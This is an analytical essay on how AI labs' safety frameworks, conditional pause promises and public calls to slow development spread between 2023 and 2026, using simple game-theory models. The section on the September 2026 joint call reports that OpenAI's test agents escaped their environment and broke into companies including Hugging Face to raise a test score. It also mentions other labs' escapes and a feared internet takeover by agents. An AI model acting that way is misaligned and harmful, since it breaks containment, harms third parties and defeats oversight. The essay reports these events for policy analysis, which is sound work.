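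Anthropic had gone about nine weeks without offering a public model of this class. In October, it opened its vetting programme to security teams more generally, with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still used the two-tier system in November, when the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model with different safeguards.

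### How governments responded

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street's banks to make sure they were preparing for attacks that used Mythos or similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

The White House then wanted tighter limits than Anthropic did. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials objected to a plan that would have given roughly 120 organisations access in total, partly because of security and a possible shortage of computing power. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was discussing additional users with the government. The larger expansion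 in June followed several weeks of work with officials.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government testing centre examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encouraged all developers of frontier models to give the government and trusted partners early access. Participation was voluntary, and the order created no licensing requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, still called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. CIO Dive reported that the order followed concern about models such as Mythos, and that Trump had scrapped an earlier version two weeks before because the industry objected.

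European officials also sought access. The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic the day before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

On 12 June, the US government went much further and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government appeared worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

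Ten days later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that this release met much less political resistance. Personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration may have contributed to the difference. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5.

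This treatment could discourage other labs from disclosing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had publicised the danger, limited access and briefed officials, yet it lost the use of its best models while a rival kept selling a comparable one. But Anthropic's disclosure also gave governments and banks time to prepare, and officials might have reacted more harshly if they had discovered the risks themselves.

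### Amodei's case for binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei used Mythos Preview to argue that AI companies should no longer regulate themselves. He explained that Anthropic had previously supported little more than laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures and test results, because nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take and stricter rules might have imposed costs without addressing the real risks. He wrote that Mythos had now shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and he expected biological risks to follow.

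Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the proposal that Anthropic published with the essay. The proposal would apply to developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic suggested a system for rating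 and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

This proposal uses a revelation to support legal requirements rather than to persuade rivals to follow an example. If the law required every large developer to pass the same tests, a cautious lab would lose less business to a careless one. In the earlier model, the law would lower t, the cost of restraint relative to its reward, without requiring labs to trust one another. But the proposal mainly controls releases. A lab could still train more capable models and use them internally as fast as it liked, so these rules alone would not pace development.

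Amodei also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic would have to follow the rules, but it already did much of what they required and was preparing to go public. The US government acted against Fable 5 within days of the essay. Anthropic objected, saying it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### How far news of restraint travels

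The table compares the three releases. Response times run from each announcement to the first comparable or competing product from a large American rival, and they do not prove that the release caused the response.

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main news for rivals | Millions would use an imperfect chatbot | Strong reasoning could be cheap and open | AI could find serious flaws by itself, and large customers wanted it |
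| First response | Google announced Bard after 68 days | OpenAI released o3-mini after 11 days | OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber after 7 days |
| Already under way | LaMDA, shown in 2021 | o3-mini, announced before R1 | OpenAI's vetted access, begun in February |
| What the release probably changed | The timing of Bard and Google's tolerance of risk | The openness of OpenAI's models and reasoning | Google's plans for a cyber model and US policy |

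Responses became faster, mainly because rivals had already done more of the work. Google had a research model in 2022 and needed to turn it into a product. By 2025 and 2026, the leading labs were close enough that each had something nearly ready to release. One lab's release therefore had less influence on whether rivals developed a capability and more on when and how they sold it.

News of Mythos's abilities influenced others more than Anthropic's restraint did. Rivals, banks and several governments acted on the news within weeks. Giving only vetted users access to the least restricted cyber models became common practice among the three largest labs, but OpenAI had done this first. No major rival responded by withholding a general model of similar strength, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers while Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

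One reason is that rivals had more to gain from matching Mythos's capability than from copying Anthropic's restraint. Once Mythos had shown that companies and governments wanted such a model, a rival could gain customers by offering one. Withholding its model would have meant giving up those customers without making Mythos any safer. Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up within 6 to 18 months made waiting look even less worthwhile, because it implied that the capability would spread whatever any one lab did.

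Anthropic also restricted who could use the model, but not how fast it trained the next one. Rivals could copy the restriction without slowing down, so the case is weak evidence of whether they would follow an example that did slow them down. They also learned the terms only after Anthropic had set them. Anthropic invited other AI companies in its announcement to help set industry standards, but OpenAI was not among the launch partners. An agreement between the two labs on who should get access and what safeguards a public release needed would have been more useful before they committed to different answers.

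## How safety frameworks spread and changed, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

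No leading lab paused. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and Musk was setting up his own lab, xAI, that month. The letter made concern about AI very public, but its signers controlled almost none of the computing power that a pause would have affected, so in the model's terms it was a public call without a large player behind it.

The proposed limit also affected labs unequally, because OpenAI had already reached it while labs with weaker models could keep training until they matched GPT-4. OpenAI therefore had the most to lose, and its example would have mattered most. In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, which rivals had no way to check.

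The letter also didn't say what a lab should look for in its own models before deciding to stop. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett observed in *Coordinated pausing* that the calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's safety framework, published in September, was built around such tests.

### Four sets of promises in eight months

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model could, for example, help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before going further. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined the higher levels only loosely because no model was close to needing them. Anthropic wanted the policy to be "exportable", meaning other companies could adopt it.

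Others soon published similar promises.

| Date | Framework | How it graded danger | When the developer would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Levels | If the required safeguards were not ready |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Four levels, from low to critical | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", after safeguards |
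| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels | It would pause or take other measures if safeguards were not ready |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul | Thresholds that each company would set | If it could not keep risks below its thresholds |

All four included thresholds set in advance, tests to see whether a model had reached them, and safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. The Seoul signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to publish their own frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and several did. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its models had crossed them.

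### Why other companies followed

Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That timing fits OpenAI, which took 90 days, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

Governments were pressing for the same thing. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Britain then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November. OpenAI announced on 26 October, a week before the summit, that it was developing one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, so that summit probably influenced its timing.

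The companies also drew on the same advisers. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, had tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities and was itself working on the idea of responsible scaling policies. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, some of them at leading labs, in which 98% agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The labs may therefore have been adopting an idea that their advisers and staff already shared.

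Anthropic's example probably shaped the form of the later frameworks and may have hastened OpenAI's. It had less to do with what happened in Seoul, where governments brought together companies from several countries at once. California, New York and the European Union later started to require or expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices matched the Californian and European rules.

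Frameworks also spread because they were inexpensive to adopt. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, it found that it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. Some other companies adopted similar filters without having to give up their competitive position.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top" and says it works in three ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented people and push rivals to match those practices, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. His main example is recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody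 has to direct it.

A rival can adopt a safety practice to attract staff without trusting Anthropic or sharing its view of the danger. Free-riding is less of a problem because the rival is acting in its own interest. But the practice must be visible to recruits and cost the company less than losing them would. A published safety framework meets both conditions. A long pause in training fails the second, because it would cost a rival far more than losing a few candidates.

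Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field. Critics have focused on this trade-off. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed recent Anthropic decisions that seemed at odds with its mission, including $500 billion in computing deals and the weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Claude Mythos Preview and supporting California's AI law when regulation was unpopular.

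The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to join both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence. If even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the benefits of the first race don't make up for the harms of the second. He also doubted the signal that recruits send, because candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic might cite a practice they don't much care about, and rivals would then overestimate its importance.

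The disagreement depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling slightly behind, and how much its lead speeds up everyone else. Nobody has measured either. But safety frameworks, one of Anthropic's best examples of a race to the top, began to spread while OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model. Anthropic wasn't leading, though it was close enough to the frontier for others to take it seriously. Amodei accepts that a race to the top works to some extent when the company behind it isn't in the lead, and this case suggests that it can work quite well for inexpensive practices.

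### OpenAI's option to relax

By 2025, labs were also writing their rivals into their frameworks. On 15 April, OpenAI published a second version of its framework, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attached several conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this. It could then adjust its requirements only if it:

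- judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledged the change publicly
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. Anthropic already had a similar clause. Since October 2024, a footnote in its policy had let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The escape clause may therefore have spread between labs in the same way as the safeguards.

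The argument for such a clause is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the least protected model that is good enough, so once that model is available, strict safeguards on others prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's worse system does not make a lab's own easier to control. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all three of its main risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

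Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions through a less noticed part of the framework. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. They do this in every such judgement, so a rival's carelessness could lead them to accept weaker safeguards even if the conditions above are not met.

The clause matters more as safeguards require more resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that new monitoring for OpenAI's Astra model had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI was then rewriting the framework. It had said in 2025 that it expected to do so before any of its models reached "Critical" capability. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity and still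 linked to the April 2025 version.

### Anthropic's promises about its rivals

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

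Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation. It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which is how players in a coordination game behave when they lose confidence in one another.

Anthropic had other reasons. One company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but governments had moved slowly.

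The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what others did from what it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, but said its first reaction was "rather negative". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it admit this openly rather than break them silently later.

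In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection |
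| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, and both firms then pace themselves together. But Anthropic promises to wait only while it is ahead, so the promise no longer binds it if a rival catches up and keeps racing. The leading labs were only a few months apart in 2026, so Anthropic would also have struggled to show that no competitor would soon have a similar model.

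The second promise comes closest to "I will slow if you slow", but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case. The chance that all four can make one is about 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models. By July 2026, Anthropic defined these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that came with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI was automating the research. In April it had added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in July it wrote that it would "strongly consider" such a pause to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic free to act cautiously but gives rivals little they can rely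 on when planning.

### When conditional promises help

A promise to slow down only if a rival does can solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, each lab gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If lab A commits to copying lab B's choice, B can no longer race while A slows down. B then gets 3 by slowing down or 2 by racing, so it slows down.

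This depends on A seeing what B does. If A reads B's choice correctly with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, B earns 3q on average by slowing and 4 − 2q by racing. Slowing is at least as good when

3q ≥ 4 − 2q,

or when q is at least 0.8. If A is right less often than that, B does better by racing, even though A means to keep its promise. Outside verification can therefore matter as much as the promise itself.

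One lab must also slow down first, because if each waits for proof that the other has slowed, neither will. A lab can avoid this by slowing down for a limited time and extending the slowdown only if its rivals slow down too.

A promise to relax safeguards if others do can lead careful labs to weaken theirs. Suppose three labs' safeguards score 8, 8 and 3 out of 10, and the two careful labs each decide to stay just one point above the careless one. The scores fall to 4, 4 and 3. If the danger comes entirely from the least protected model, little has changed. If each lab adds its own danger, the total rises because the two careful labs have become more dangerous. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent that increase, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition holds.

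Labs' threat to relax their safeguards if a competitor does can still support restraint, because the competitor gains less from weakening its own safeguards when it knows others will match it. This works only if the competitor cares about the joint outcome, and a developer that releases a dangerous system with few safeguards may not.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses also work differently when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply unless it has strong evidence about its competitors. Because labs usually know little about one another's unreleased models, OpenAI's safeguards tend to stay in place, while Anthropic's promises tend not to apply. OpenAI's wording therefore gives rivals more assurance in uncertain cases, although critics saw it as the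 start of a race to the bottom.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett had proposed a more direct way to link labs' decisions in September 2023, within two weeks of Anthropic's first policy. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
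3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The developer contains and studies the model, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not easily reproduce the dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett suggested that resuming might need to meet a higher standard than stopping.

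They compared four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who makes sure that labs pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Money and prestige may matter more to a lab than public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The labs, through a contract with penalties | A lab may pay the penalty and continue, and the contract may break competition law |
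| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every lab's models | Labs may not want to give one organisation so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Governments must first pass the rules |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor offered the best balance between desirability and feasibility. In the model's terms, this version removes several obstacles. The auditor tells every lab about a failed test, so each knows that the others know. The labs stop together, so none has to go first and hope that others follow. The auditor also decides when they may resume, which matters because labs whose own models had not failed would probably want to restart sooner.

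Competition law was the main legal worry, because rivals that agree to limit what they develop can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett thought separate contracts with a third party might avoid the problem, but they were not competition lawyers and left the question open. They suggested the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft and two other leading developers had set up that July to represent the industry, could require its members to commit to pausing.

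The scheme would also create new temptations. Labs that run their own tests might design them so that their models pass. If several auditors used different tests, a lab that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. And a lab outside the scheme would learn from the announcement that a new capability was possible, and could pursue it while its rivals were paused.

Deciding what counts as a failed test is one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, according to Alaga and Schuett, who did not propose specific thresholds. Anthropic's later experience supports their caution. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous,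 partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. The company added safeguards to its own models as a precaution. A mutual auditor with the same evidence would have had to decide whether to stop every lab in the scheme.

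## The joint call to slow AI development in September 2026

Labs' safety frameworks mainly covered the release of finished models, but the incident that alarmed the industry in July 2026 happened during an internal test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

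*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The attack caused no injuries and little economic damage. But *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their test environments. It cited a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how labs thought about scaling safely. Several labs therefore had their own reasons to worry well before their leaders jointly called for a slowdown.

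### From the employee statement to the resignation

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement soon had 1,224 signatures, according to Semafor. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

The statement contained no request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of pausing later. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Public signals play much the same role in global-game theory.

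Sam Altman spoke to reporters on Capitol Hill the next day. He said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he also backed legislation to slow development. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions".

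OpenAI then slowed part of its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra experiments that did not yet meet new security standards.

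Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the security work had delayed its research, but the pause was a weak signal to rivals. According to Fortune, OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level, so the pause partly carried out an existing promise. OpenAI did not ask other labs to match the pause, nor did it explain how outsiders could check when training resumed. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

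The warnings became sharper after that release. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

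The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. OpenAI nevertheless called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

### Nine hours on 12 September

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of that Saturday. The table's last column adds what each person had said or done earlier.

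| US Eastern time | Who | Statement | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Signed the July statement |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the 2023 pause letter but not the industry's later calls |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Backed legislation to slow AI in July |
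| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but the details needed work | Said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if all the others were willing |

At the end of 2025, these four labs had about 84% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to the five leading American labs, the fifth being Meta. In the model, a slowdown by the four could succeed without Meta only if θ was at most 0.84.

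But none of the three men who endorsed the essay that day said how much his company would slow down, or when. They agreed that AI development should slow down, and a lab could agree with that without giving anything up.

### The essay's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had started to advance much faster that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

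He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two for research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside assessors such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
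2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help with the legal obstacles.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. This step makes a later slowdown easier to sustain, though it does not itself slow AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can keep to a slower pace only if each would soon notice another speeding up. Giving a few evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than months of delay, so Anthropic's commitment was good evidence that it would accept scrutiny and weaker evidence that it would slow down.

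The other two steps depend on each other more than their order suggests. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Epoch AI put that lead at 7 months on average, while he hoped to gain a year or two. Coordination among democracies might therefore provide only about half the time he wanted, unless Chinese labs also slowed down because they had less to learn from American ones.

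Amodei described several possible global agreements, which Huamani and Chan listed in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thought a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

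### What the essay caused

The endorsements came so quickly that the essay appears to have influenced the whole industry. It could have changed what rivals believed about the danger, or only what they believed about one another. The rivals might also have been responding mainly to politics.

In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab slows down only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Two labs that both want a joint slowdown will still race if each gives the other only a 50% chance of slowing. If public statements raise that estimate to 70%, both will slow down, even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

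It is hard to believe that Anthropic acted as a large player whose view persuaded OpenAI. OpenAI should then have known less than Anthropic or have had reason to defer to it. But OpenAI had more computing power, had just released the strongest public model, and knew more about the Hugging Face incident than anyone else. Anthropic's influence better explains Musk's endorsement, because he had stayed out of the industry's recent calls. But he had signed the pause letter in 2023, so Amodei didn't have to persuade him of the idea.

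The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is that, within days, Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would use them too.

OpenAI seems to have reached the general conclusion on its own. Altman had called for pacing in July, the company had paused some training in August, and Pachocki had published his warning six days before Amodei's essay. In an interview on 11 September, the day before the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The essay probably helped make OpenAI's existing view common knowledge.

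The employee statement had already made many people's concern public in July, but it did not lead to a joint slowdown. Chief executives, unlike employees, can commit their companies, so each lab learned something new about its rivals from the essay and the replies. If the labs had lacked only this information, they should have started slowing down soon afterwards.

Politics may also explain the timing. The congressional elections were seven weeks away, and lawmakers were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

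OpenAI's lobbying gives some support to this view. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The elections are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's August pause, which was costly and came before Coxon's resignation made AI risk an urgent issue in Congress. But the company was already under political pressure, since the White House had set itself a deadline of 1 August for a safety framework.

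Better evidence could separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Rivals followed a large player | Internal estimates of the danger, or training plans, that changed because of the essay |
| The essay created common knowledge | Earlier records showing that labs would slow if others did, followed by real slowing once the others had spoken |
| Labs responded to politics | Continued lobbying against binding rules, and less interest in pacing once the elections had passed or new laws looked unlikely |

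It would also help to know who saw the essay before publication. Musk replied in about an hour and Altman in two and a half. If they had read a draft, their endorsements may reflect an earlier agreement rather than the effect of publication.

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI had largely made up its mind before the essay, that the political pressure helps explain why so many leaders spoke on one day, and that Anthropic shaped the first concrete proposal. Musk and Hassabis said too little to show what motivated them.

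### Sacks's challenge

Late that night, David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to prove that they meant it. Sacks chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the labs that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it".

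He rejected the labs' requests to the government, which he saw as asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process to replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. He also questioned METR's independence. If the labs did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, their call was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

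Whether this is a fair test depends on whether the labs face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, Sacks had a point, because the labs need a way to verify one another's pace but not a law. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, even labs that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would need someone to enforce it.

Accepting Sacks's challenge would be strong evidence of a lab's good faith, but refusing would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere lab has a 20% chance of slowing down without government help and an insincere one has a 5% chance. An observer who starts out thinking a lab is 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to 80% if the lab slows down, but lower it only to about 46% if it doesn't.

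Sacks probably didn't want the labs to accept. According to Berkowitz, he spent the same day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He later told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The resignation did increase support for rules that Anthropic wanted. But Coxon had publicly accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange message for the company to arrange shortly before selling shares to the public.

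### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Sacks and other critics had made this charge before. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described their concern in July that safety rules could entrench the largest labs by making it harder for competitors to release models, especially models that anyone can download.

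If safety testing costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A rule can both reduce danger and protect large companies, so a lab's benefit from a rule does not show that the rule is bad or that the lab's concern is false.

Amodei had answered the charge in August, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow down frontier companies. His June proposal partly supports this, since it would exempt smaller developers. At the same testing cost, a company that had just reached the proposal's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on testing. The exemption protects most start-ups, but a new company would still face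 the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

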